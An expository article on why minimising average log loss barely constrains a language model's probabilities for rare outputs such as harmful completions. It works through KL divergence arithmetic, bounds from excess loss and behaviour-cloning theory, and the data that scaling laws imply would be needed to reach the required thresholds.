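# How weakly log loss constrains the probabilities of rare outputs

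## Log loss and rare outputs

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it to minimize average log loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the text that actually occurred. Because the loss is averaged over all the training data, errors in the probabilities of very rare outputs barely change it. A model can therefore come very close to the best possible loss and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how often a rare output should appear.

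Suppose a chatbot receives the same request a million times. The context is everything the model is given before it predicts (here the request and any instructions that precede it), and the completion is its whole reply. In this context, a harmful completion has a true probability p of one in a million, meaning that the process behind the training data produces it about once in a million replies, but the model gives it a probability q of one in a thousand. Over the million requests, the model writes the harmful completion about a thousand times instead of about once.

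In absolute terms this is a tiny error, since q and p differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In relative terms it is enormous. Someone who only wants the likeliest reply can ignore it, but an operator at scale cannot. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that people query language models billions of times a day, and that a million daily queries at one-in-a-million odds already come to about one harmful output a day. (That is the average; by chance, some 37 percent of days would pass without any.)

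A small test will probably miss the error. If a tester sends the request a hundred times to the model that errs one time in a thousand, there is a 90 percent chance that no response will be harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployment involves billions a day.

The model's probability q can also be far below the true probability p, which is the worrying error when the model is used to estimate the chance of an accident.

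### Log loss by hand

The log loss on a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The loss is 0 if the model gave that outcome probability 1, 0.693 nats if it gave probability one half, and 13.8 nats if it gave one in a million. A model's log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of these losses over many predictions.

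Suppose a text stops after "The meeting is on" and only three words can follow. The table compares a model that has the true probabilities with one that has the wrong probabilities for Monday and Friday.

| Next word | True probability p | Loss at p (nats) | Model's probability q | Loss at q (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| Tuesday | 1/4 | 1.386 | 1/4 | 1.386 |
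| Friday | 1/4 | 1.386 | 1/2 | 0.693 |

In four typical cases, Monday comes up twice and the other two days once each. The model with the true probabilities then has an average loss of (0.693 + 0.693 + 1.386 + 1.386) / 4 = 1.040 nats, and the other model averages (1.386 + 1.386 + 1.386 + 0.693) / 4 = 1.213 nats. The true model's loss is the entropy floor, the lowest average any model can achieve here. It is above zero because the next word is uncertain. The gap of 0.173 nats is the second model's excess loss, usually written ε. The second model has the lower loss when the word is Friday, so the two models have to be compared on their average loss.

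The excess also comes out directly, row by row, if one weights the logarithm of p/q by p. Monday contributes 1/2 × ln 2 = 0.347, Tuesday nothing, and Friday 1/4 × ln(1/2) = −0.173, which again makes 0.173. This weighted sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's. In general, with sums over all possible outcomes,

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q),

or: average log loss equals entropy plus KL divergence. The entropy depends only on the data. Training can reduce only the second term.

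That second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the model has every probability right. The proof takes one line. For any positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = q/p, multiply by p and add up over the outcomes that can occur:

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0.

The left side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if q/p is 1 for every outcome that can occur, which leaves no probability for any other outcome. A forecaster therefore minimises expected log loss only by reporting the true probabilities. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, derive the log score's strict propriety from the same inequality.

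So log loss has the right optimum, even for rare outputs. But the proof doesn't show how steeply the loss rises as a model moves away from that optimum, and for a rare output it rises very slowly. In the million-request case, being wrong by a factor of a thousand adds only about a thousandth of a nat per reply to the model's loss.

Part of the reason is that the log score depends only on the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred, a property Dawid and Musio call strict locality. In the one reply in a million where the harmful completion occurs, the loss depends directly on that completion's probability. In the other 999,999, its probability affects the loss only because probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the model assigns to the harmful completion reduces the total left for the harmless ones.

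*Fine-tuning of Language Models with Discriminator* (2018) noted that cross-entropy puts little weight on outputs with low true probability, because it is an average under the true distribution. The paper concluded that a model's probabilities may be wrong for very rare words, and also for frequent words that are rare in a particular context.

Some proposals for safe AI rely on a training objective with a single optimum, so it matters whether training reaches that optimum or only comes near it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require an objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by applying Bayes' rule to a prior and the observed data. Real training stops short of this minimum, and they acknowledge that a predictor may still be overconfident on some rarely encountered queries after finite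 training.

### Many contexts, one average

A real model predicts in a vast number of contexts, and its reported loss is an average over all of them. The split into entropy and divergence survives the averaging. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss as the average entropy of the next token plus the average KL divergence, both over contexts. If f is the share of the data that a context makes up, then

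ε = Σ f × (KL divergence in that context),

with the sum running over contexts. An error in a context that makes up a thousandth of the data counts for a thousandth of what it would cost if the data held nothing else.

Nobody knows the entropy floor of natural text, so nobody knows ε exactly. A model's loss on a word does not show how much of it comes from the language and how much from the model. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) argues that separating the two would take human judgements of what might have come next. Researchers usually estimate the floor by plotting loss against model size or computing power, fitting a curve that levels off, and extrapolating to the level it approaches. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interpreted its fitted constants this way and the rest of the loss as an approximation to the KL divergence,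 but this interpretation depends on assumptions about what happens with unlimited data and computing power.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this for recent models on web text from August 2026. The lowest loss they measured was 0.3337 nats per byte, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. Their best-fitting floor is 0.317, which would make that model's excess about 0.016. But floors from 0.260 up to the measured loss fit acceptably, so the excess could be anything from almost nothing to 0.074 nats per byte, or 22 percent of the loss. The uncertainty about the floor is larger than the best estimate of the excess, which is a problem for any argument that starts from an upper bound on the model's excess loss.

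### Rare outputs and rare contexts

A rare output is one whose true probability is very small in its context, however common the context may be. For example, a customer-service bot often gets requests to reset a password, and a reply that discloses another customer's address should be a rare output in that common context. A rare context, such as a question in a language that appears only a handful of times in the training data, is a different problem because the model may misjudge even the most likely reply. If such a context makes up a millionth of the data and the model's divergence there is very large, at 5 nats, it adds only 0.000005 nats to ε.

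The frequency of a context and the probability of an output within it multiply. If a context makes up a thousandth of the data and an output has probability one in a million within it, the pair appears on average once in a billion examples.

Research on rare failures divides along similar lines. Angell and colleagues distinguish the distribution of inputs that elicit harmful outputs from the distribution of outputs that a model generates for one fixed input. They study the second and report that, for some queries, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies low-probability estimation, which earlier researchers began by sampling inputs, and treats work on a single fixed query as complementary. Sampling from a model in either way estimates q but not p, so the size of the error remains unknown.

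A model can also easily get the overall rate of an output right and its probability in individual contexts wrong. If a harmful completion has probability one in a thousand in one of a thousand equally common contexts, and never occurs in the others, its overall rate is one in a million. A model that gives it probability one in a million in every context is therefore perfectly calibrated on this output, but in the only context where the output occurs, the model's probability is a thousand times too low. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the general point with a predictor that ignores the context and always predicts overall word frequencies, which is fully calibrated but a very poor model of language.

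### Tokens and completions

Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so its log loss is the sum of the tokens' losses. Developers usually report the mean loss per token, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines the training loss this way.

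A completion can have a probability of one in a million without containing any unlikely token. For example, twenty tokens with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability just under one in a million. Small errors on each token can also multiply into a thousandfold error on the completion. If the model gives each of those twenty tokens 0.71 instead of 0.5, the whole completion becomes about a thousand times too probable. The same error could also come from a single token, such as the first word of the reply, where a refusal and a compliant answer first differ.

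"The probability of a harmful completion" has to mean the total probability of all the completions that someone would class as harmful, because any particular text of a few hundred words is extremely improbable, even a harmless one. Jones and colleagues faced this problem when they studied requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, and they used three measures. The first was the probability of a specific sentence containing the instructions, which takes only one run of the model to compute but may be a poor guide to how often the model gives useful help in other words. The second was the probability of one key word in that sentence given the words before it. This also takes one run and gives higher numbers, but it assumes an attacker can write the start of the reply. The third was the share of sampled replies with usable instructions, which is closest to what matters but takes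 many samples to measure when that share is small.

Excess loss also depends on the unit, so a figure that looks negligible per token can be large for a completion. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) bounds the KL divergence of a whole sequence divided by its length T, so an excess of ε per token permits a divergence of T × ε over the sequence. At the central estimate of 0.016 nats per byte, a passage of 1,000 bytes has an excess of about 16 nats.

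Most of the arithmetic that follows covers the simplest case, a single prediction, such as one token, in a common context. The same arithmetic applies to completions if one treats the whole reply as a single outcome and counts the loss per reply, as in the million-request case. It includes the frequency f where a context is uncommon enough to reduce the penalty further.

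## What a wrong probability for a rare output costs

Suppose a model has every probability in a context right except that of one rare output. The output's true probability is p and the model gives it q, which leaves 1 − q for all the other outputs together instead of 1 − p. The cheapest way to absorb the difference is to scale the others by a common factor, (1 − q)/(1 − p), because this keeps their proportions correct. The KL divergence then becomes

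D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the expected increase in log loss from the error, in nats per prediction. The first term covers predictions where the rare output occurs, and the second covers all the others. If the model also gets the proportions among the other outputs wrong, the loss rises by a further 1 − p times the divergence between their true and predicted proportions, so D is the smallest increase the error can cause.

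The formula treats the prediction as a yes-or-no forecast of whether the rare output occurs. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) worked through the equivalent score for earthquake forecasts, using an event with a true probability of one in a thousand. They chose that figure because it was comparable to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila in the days before the one that struck there.

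In the million-request case, p is one in a million and q is one in a thousand. The first term is 0.000001 × ln(1/1000), or −0.0000069. The second is 0.999999 × ln(0.999999/0.999), or 0.0009995. They add up to 0.00099 nats.

### A shortcut for small probabilities

The proof that the KL divergence is never negative rested on the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1. The gap between the two sides of that inequality also gives the size of the cost. Since the true probabilities and the model's probabilities both add up to 1, one can add q − p to every output's term without changing the total:

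Σ p ln(p/q) = Σ [p ln(p/q) + q − p] = Σ p (q/p − 1 − ln(q/p)).

In this form no term is negative, so each can be read as one output's own share of the cost. If the model overestimates an output by a factor m, then q/p = m and the share is

p (m − 1 − ln m).

If it underestimates the output by a factor m, then q/p = 1/m and the share is

p (ln m − 1 + 1/m).

The other outputs also add to the loss, because their probabilities have all shifted slightly, but for small p and q they add only about (q − p)²/2. In the million-request case, this is 0.0000005 nats out of 0.00099. The rare output's share is therefore a good approximation to the total added loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* derives the same two expressions as a special case of a family of losses for small probabilities.

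The table gives the part of each expression that depends on m. Multiplying by p gives the cost in nats.

| Factor m | Overestimate: m − 1 − ln m | Underestimate: ln m − 1 + 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 94 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 5.9 |

The cost of an underestimate grows very slowly. Each further factor of ten adds only about 2.3 × p, so even a millionfold underestimate costs just 12.8 × p. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) gives the general reason: log loss does respond to the ratio between the true and the forecast probability, but the logarithm dampens the response, and the true probability then multiplies it. (Some other scoring rules lack that multiplier, such as the Itakura–Saito loss in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which depends only on the ratio.)

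For a large overestimate, m − 1 − ln m is close to m, so the added loss is close to mp, which is q. This is roughly the amount of probability that the model has misplaced, and it hardly depends on how rare the output really is. For example, giving the harmful completion a probability of one in a thousand adds 0.00099 nats if it occurs once in a million replies, and −ln(1 − q), or 0.00100 nats, if it never occurs.

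Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, goes further and states that the training objective puts zero penalty on probability given to outputs absent from the data. The term for such an output is zero in the usual formula. But giving it probability q takes that probability from the outputs that do occur and raises the loss on them by −ln(1 − q), which is a small but nonzero penalty.

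### Some worked cases

The next table applies the exact formula to several errors. For comparison, the last column gives the probability of heads that would increase the loss by the same amount if predicted for a fair coin.

| True probability p | Model's probability q | Error | Expected cost D (nats) | Same cost as calling a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 times too high | 0.00099 | 47.8% |
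| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 times too low | 0.0000059 | 49.8% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times too low | 0.0059 | 44.6% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times too high | 0.00000099 | 49.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | twice too high | 0.00000031 | 49.96% |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 10% too low | 0.0050 | 45% |

If a model's probability for a fair coin is off by d, its expected log loss rises by about 2d². An error of five percentage points therefore adds about 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, five times as much as the thousandfold overestimate in the first row. Few people would bother to correct a model that gives 47.8 percent to a word that should follow half the time, but that error adds as much loss as writing the harmful completion a thousand times too often. The thousandfold underestimate in the second row adds as much as an error of less than a fifth of a percentage point on the coin.

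The 45 percent estimate for the coin is 10 percent too low in relative terms. The same relative error on a one-in-a-million output would raise the expected log loss by 0.0000000054 nats, about a millionth of the increase for the coin.

The fourth row matters at the scale considered in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), where more than a billion users run agents at the same time. If each user's agent runs once, a model that gives failure a probability a thousand times too high would produce about a thousand failures instead of one, but its average log loss would be only a millionth of a nat higher.

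### Overestimates and underestimates

In the first two rows of the table, overestimating an output's probability a thousandfold adds 168 times as much to the expected log loss as underestimating it a thousandfold. This seems to contradict log loss's reputation for punishing forecasters who thought something nearly impossible and then saw it happen. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the log score as harsh on extremely low probabilities for the eventual outcome, and infinitely harsh on a probability of zero. Serafini and colleagues likewise find that it heavily penalises overconfidence.

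The reputation comes from the single occasion when the unlikely output occurs, while D is an average over all occasions. In a typical million replies, the harmful completion occurs once. The table compares each wrong model's total loss with that of a model with the true probabilities.

| Model's probability q | Extra loss on the one harmful reply | Extra loss on the other 999,999 | Total extra loss (nats) |
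|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (too high) | −6.9 | +999.5 | +992.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ (too low) | +6.9 | −1.0 | +5.9 |

On the harmful reply, the underestimating model has a loss of 20.7 nats, where the true probability would give 13.8. The overestimating model does better than the true probability there, by the same 6.9 nats. But it has also taken a thousandth of the probability away from harmless replies, which raises its loss by 0.001 nats on each of the other 999,999. The underestimating model's loss on those replies barely changes, because the true probability of the harmful reply was already so small that lowering it further frees very little.

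When p is small, overestimating it by any factor m > 1 raises the expected log loss more than underestimating it by the same factor. The difference between the two increases is p(m − 1/m − 2 ln m). This is zero at m = 1 and has a slope of p(1 − 1/m)², which is positive for every m above 1. The difference is slight for small errors; at a factor of two, the overestimate raises the loss only 1.6 times as much as the underestimate.

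Assigning a probability of exactly zero to an output that can occur, however rarely, does make the expected log loss infinite. But the loss grows so slowly as the probability approaches zero that this does little to prevent severe underestimates. For a one-in-a-million output, an underestimate would have to be below 10⁻⁴³⁷ to add as much expected loss as the thousandfold overestimate. Language models also don't normally assign zero. Aboulalaâ notes that they turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability.

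The asymmetry reverses when errors are equal in absolute size instead of equal in ratio. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that when two yes-or-no forecasts miss by the same amount in opposite directions, log loss favours the one that gives the rarer outcome too much probability. For example, suppose an output has p = 10⁻⁶ and the forecasts miss by 0.9 × 10⁻⁶. The overestimate is 1.9 times p and adds 0.00000026 nats to the expected loss. The underestimate is a tenth of p and adds 0.0000014 nats, about five times as much. Both results are correct, but Machete's covers only errors smaller than p, since a probability cannot go below zero. Most errors that would worry an operator are overestimates by far more than p.

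Giving 10⁻⁶ to an output whose true probability is 10⁻³ adds 0.0059 nats to the expected loss, six times as much as giving 10⁻³ to an output whose true probability is 10⁻⁶. If the two cases are equally likely and a model can't tell them apart, it minimises its expected loss by assigning the average of the two probabilities, about 5 × 10⁻⁴. That is 500 times too high if the true probability is 10⁻⁶. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) attributes to this kind of hedging the small probabilities that language models give to words that don't fit the context. So uncertainty can push a model towards overestimates, even though overestimating a given probability by some factor increases the loss more than underestimating it by the same factor.

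*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the KL penalty developers most commonly use in reinforcement learning runs in the opposite direction, from the new model to the reference model it started from. In that direction, raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand increases the KL divergence by about 0.0059 nats instead of 0.00099.

### Context frequency and several errors at once

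These increases in loss are all for a prediction in the context where the error occurs. The error adds only f × D to the average loss over all the data. If the request in the example makes up a thousandth of the data, the thousandfold overestimate adds 0.00000099 nats to the average. If the request makes up a millionth, the overestimate adds about a billionth of a nat.

Averaging over tokens instead of replies also makes the extra loss smaller. If each reply is 500 tokens long and the whole error is in the first token, 0.00099 nats per reply becomes about 0.000002 nats per token, even if the data contains only this one request.

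Within one context, the extra loss from several outputs with wrong probabilities is roughly the sum of the extra loss from each, as long as their total probability stays small. If a model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to each of ten completions whose true probability is one in a million, its expected loss rises by 0.00997 nats, almost exactly ten times the increase for one such completion. With a hundred of them, the model has misplaced a tenth of its probability, and the increase is 0.105 nats, slightly more than a hundred times the 0.00099 nats for one.

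Log loss therefore limits how many rare outputs a model can greatly overestimate. The model cannot assign a thousand times too much probability to very many one-in-a-million outputs in the same context without a visible rise in its loss. Log loss limits underestimates much less. If the probabilities of a hundred such outputs are all a thousand times too low, the loss rises by only 0.0006 nats in total.

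Misplaced probability can do a lot of damage while adding little to the log loss. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model that puts 3 percent of its probability at each step on implausible tokens. If none of those tokens should ever occur, this adds 0.03 nats per token to the loss. But a 500-token text sampled from the model is almost certain to contain at least one of them, and everything the model generates after it will build on the mistake.

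### Which errors are expensive

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) sums up the pattern: the KL divergence heavily penalises a low probability for a common event, and penalises extra probability for a very unlikely one much less. The following errors are expensive when they occur in a common context:

- Too little probability for a common output. Giving 5 percent to a word that should follow half the time costs 0.83 nats.
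- Overconfidence about an outcome that is only fairly likely. If an answer is right 90 percent of the time and the model gives it 99.99 percent, the cost is 0.60 nats. This too is a thousandfold underestimate, but of a wrong answer with a true probability of one in ten.
- A large total of misplaced probability. If the model spreads a tenth of its probability over outputs that never occur, the cost is 0.105 nats, however it divides that tenth among them.
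- A probability of zero for anything that can occur, which costs infinitely much in expectation.

Others cost next to nothing:

- A rare output's probability that is wrong by a large factor, provided both p and q are small. An overestimate costs at most about q, and an underestimate costs p times a number that is rarely above ten or twenty.
- A wrong mixture of rare outputs with the right total. Suppose one reply in a thousand is bad, and of every thousand bad replies 999 are merely rude and one is dangerous. A model that has the total right but makes the two kinds equally likely produces the dangerous reply 500 times too often, at a cost of 0.00069 nats.
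- Almost any error in a context that is itself rare enough.

A model's log loss can be close to that of a good model even when almost all of its output is worthless. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an image model that produces noise 99 percent of the time and otherwise samples from a good model. It assigns any real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does, so its loss is higher by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats per image. This difference is small, since the losses of different models can be thousands of nats apart even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

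*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes the same point about text, using a model that writes only the word "yay" 99 percent of the time. This adds at most 4.6 nats to the log loss per document, nearly five thousand times what the thousandfold overestimate adds. But for documents of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, less than the loss added by giving a fair coin a 45 percent chance of heads.

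## What a small excess loss guarantees, and how small it would have to be

If a model's excess loss in some context is ε, no error it makes there can add more than ε to the loss. This limits the total probability the model can give to outputs that should be rare or absent. But it barely constrains the ratio of the model's probability q to the true probability p for an output with p below ε.

### The guarantee in a single context

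Take any set A of outputs, such as all replies that disclose another customer's address. Write P(A) for its true probability and Q(A) for the model's. The KL divergence between the full distributions is the sum of three parts: the divergence for the yes-or-no question whether the output is in A, P(A) times the divergence among outputs inside A, and 1 − P(A) times the divergence among outputs outside A. None of the three can be negative, so the first part alone is at most ε:

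P(A) ln(P(A)/Q(A)) + (1 − P(A)) ln((1 − P(A))/(1 − Q(A))) ≤ ε.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that merging outcomes into groups can lower a KL divergence but never raise it.

If the outputs in A never truly occur, the left side reduces to −ln(1 − Q(A)), and therefore

Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε),

which is just under ε when ε is small. With an excess of 0.0001 nats per reply, at most one reply in 10,000 can be of a kind that never truly occurs. The limit covers all such kinds together, however many there are. An operator with a million such requests a day could still see 100 of these replies daily.

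For outputs that do occur, the same inequality gives lower and upper limits on q. The table shows them for an excess of 0.0001 nats.

| True probability p | Lowest q permitted | Highest q permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.493 | 0.507 |
| 0.01 | 0.0087 | 0.0115 |
| 0.001 | 0.00062 | 0.0015 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
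| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If an output has p = 0.001, which is ten times ε, its q must be within a factor of about 1.6 of p. When p equals ε, q can be three times too high or six times too low. For rarer outputs, the upper limit on q levels off near ε, while the lower limit rapidly approaches zero. A model with this excess loss could produce a one-in-a-million completion a hundred times too often, or almost never.

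So a small excess loss guarantees absolute accuracy for every output, but relative accuracy only for outputs whose true probability is well above ε.

### Uncommon contexts and long completions

If the average excess over all contexts is ε, the excess in a context that makes up a share f of the data can be as large as ε/f. If the average is 0.0001 nats per reply and a request makes up a thousandth of the data, the excess on that request could be 0.1 nats. Up to 9.5 percent of the model's replies to it could then be of a kind that never occurs under the true distribution. For a request that makes up one part in 100,000, the excess could be 10 nats, so the small average guarantees almost nothing about the replies to it.

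But errors this large cannot be widespread. Contexts with an excess loss more than 100 times the average make up less than 1 percent of the data, because otherwise they would push the average above ε. If the average is 0.0001 nats, then on 99 percent of requests the model gives at most 1 percent of its probability to outputs whose true probability is zero. This holds if requests arrive in the same proportions as in the data, but it does not protect against a user who looks for the other 1 percent.

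The guarantee is also weaker for longer completions. Over a completion of T = 500 tokens, an excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats. Since 1 − e⁻⁵ is 0.993, the bound would allow 99.3 percent of completions to be texts whose true probability is zero. A model that misplaces 1 percent of its probability at every step, much like the one in Aboulalaâ's example, reaches this limit. Lowering the limit to 1 percent of completions would require an excess of at most 0.00002 nats per token.

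### Guarantees that do not grow with length

Multiplying by T gives the best bound available from the per-token loss alone, but knowing how the model learned can give a better one. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners that copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Text generation fits this description if the expert is the process that produced the data, each token is an action, and a whole completion is a trajectory. In earlier analyses, small errors compounded from step to step, so the bounds worsened as trajectories got longer.

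In the simplest version of their result, the learner has a finite list of candidate policies (rules that give each possible action a probability) and picks the one with the lowest log loss on n recorded trajectories. The expert's own policy has to be on the list. Error here means the squared Hellinger distance between the true and the learned distribution over whole trajectories, Σ(√p − √q)². If the list has K policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ this distance is at most

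2 ln(K/δ)/n.

Length does not appear in the formula, but it can still have an effect through K if longer tasks need a longer list. When Foster and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, error grew with length, which they attributed to the more complex policy that longer sequences require.

What this means for rare events follows from a lemma in the same paper. Applied to a set A, it gives

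Q(A) ≤ 2P(A) + squared Hellinger distance.

Suppose the distance is 0.0001 and a harmful completion has a true probability of one in a million. The model's probability can then be at most 0.000102, which is again about a hundred times the true value. The lemma also holds with P and Q exchanged, which gives Q(A) ≥ (P(A) − distance)/2, but the right side is negative here, so it sets no useful lower limit. A model that gives the harmful completion zero probability adds only one millionth to the distance.

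Reducing the distance itself to one in a million would take 2,000,000 × ln(K/δ) trajectories. The guarantee also requires the true process to be on the list, an assumption that is hard to defend for human text. Foster and colleagues give a version without that assumption, but it adds a term for how far the best available policy is from the expert, and this term is also absolute.

The KL divergence does not escape the dependence on length in the same way. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) constructed a family of models with a single parameter. For any method that picks a member of this family, there is a true distribution for which the divergence over a whole sequence is at least T/(4n) with probability at least one quarter.

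Chen and colleagues therefore looked at a different quantity, which they call coverage: the share of true completions that the model makes at least N times too improbable. This share is at most the KL divergence divided by (ln N − 1), so an excess loss of 5 nats would allow up to 85 percent of true completions to be a thousand times too improbable. They prove that a model trained on log loss can do much better than this limit, in some cases almost independently of length. On a graph-reasoning task, they also saw coverage get worse during training while the KL divergence kept falling.

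But coverage weights each completion by its true probability. If a model can never produce a particular one-in-a-million completion, that adds only one millionth to the share it fails to cover, so a proof that this share is small does not rule out the omission.

### The loss that would rule out a given error

For an output with p = 10⁻⁶, the expected excess loss D from giving it probability q is also a threshold. If the model's excess loss is below D, the model cannot be giving the output probability q, or any probability further from p on the same side. The last column of the table multiplies this threshold by 0.0001 and divides it by 500, because it assumes that the request makes up one in 10,000 examples and that every completion in the data is 500 tokens long.

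| Model probability to rule out | Error | Excess needed, per completion in that context (nats) | Excess needed, per token over all data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 times too high | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 times too high | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 times too high | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | twice too high | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 times too low | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |

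We would have to know that a model's excess loss is below 0.0000000002 nats per token to conclude from its loss that it does not write this harmful completion a thousand times too often. To rule out a twofold overestimate, the excess would have to be more than 3,000 times smaller still. If the request were more common, these thresholds would rise in proportion, but by a factor of 10,000 at most.

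These figures are worst cases, which assume that a model's entire excess loss comes from a single rare output. In a real model with an excess of 0.05 nats per token, nearly all of the excess may come from slightly wrong probabilities for ordinary words, and the probability of the harmful completion may be about right. The loss allows a thousandfold error but doesn't make one likely, and only evidence from the model itself can show whether the error exists.

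### How much data a lower loss takes

Researchers summarise how the loss falls with more parameters and data in formulas known as scaling laws. The most widely used one comes from the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. For a model with N parameters and M training tokens, it is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β.

Here E is the estimated entropy floor, and the other two terms are the excess. A larger model reduces the first excess term, and more data reduces the second. B/M^β would remain even with an infinitely large model, and cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/β) times as much data. The exponent β therefore determines whether more data could ever bring the excess down to the thresholds in the table.

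Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.285. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published figure and got 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted a separate curve to the reconstructed data for each model size. Most of their exponents lie between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41.

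Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, changed the formula. In the Chinchilla version, the benefit of extra data does not depend on the size of the model, and they found that it does. Their version raises the sum of the two shrinking terms to a power k:

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/M^β)^k.

For an infinitely large model, the excess then falls as M to the power −βk. They fitted both formulas to a grid of their own training runs and to Farseer, a larger grid that other researchers published in 2025. The last column of the next table follows from the fitted exponents.

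| Fit | Exponent for data | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.285 | 3,200 times as much |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 540 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, average | 0.41 | 270 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.31 | 1,700 times |
| The same runs, new formula | 0.20 | 130,000 times |
| Farseer runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.24 | 15,000 times |
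| The same runs, new formula | 0.16 | 1.8 million times |

The new formula implies much slower progress because it also sets a lower floor for the loss. More of the loss then counts as excess, and that excess must shrink more slowly to fit the same measurements.

In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, one of the more optimistic, training on 10 trillion tokens leaves a data term of 0.037 nats per token. By a rough calculation, reducing that to the first threshold, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, means cutting it by a little over eight orders of magnitude, which would take about 4 × 10³⁵ tokens. This calculation extends the curve more than twenty orders of magnitude beyond the data behind it, and better training methods could change both the constants and the exponents, so it isn't a forecast. But the result makes it very unlikely that developers could reach such thresholds by adding data.

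Some of the slowness may come from language itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the data exponent from how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The observed losses are consistent with the prediction.

Another explanation is architectural. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that, in eight sizes of the Pythia language model, the loss above each model's fitted floor is roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of training time. At that rate, reducing this excess tenfold takes about a thousand times as much training. The paper attributes the rate to attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant earlier tokens.

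For comparison, Barkeshli and colleagues study text in which each word depends only on the one before. They show that a learner that counts word pairs in such text has an excess loss proportional to 1/M, where M is the amount of data, so a tenfold cut takes ten times the data. When they trained small transformers on such text, the average exponent was 0.55 rather than 1, so the same cut would take about 70 times the data.

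### Why nobody can read the excess off the loss

Even if a model met one of these thresholds, we could not tell from its loss, because estimates of the entropy floor differ by far more than the thresholds.

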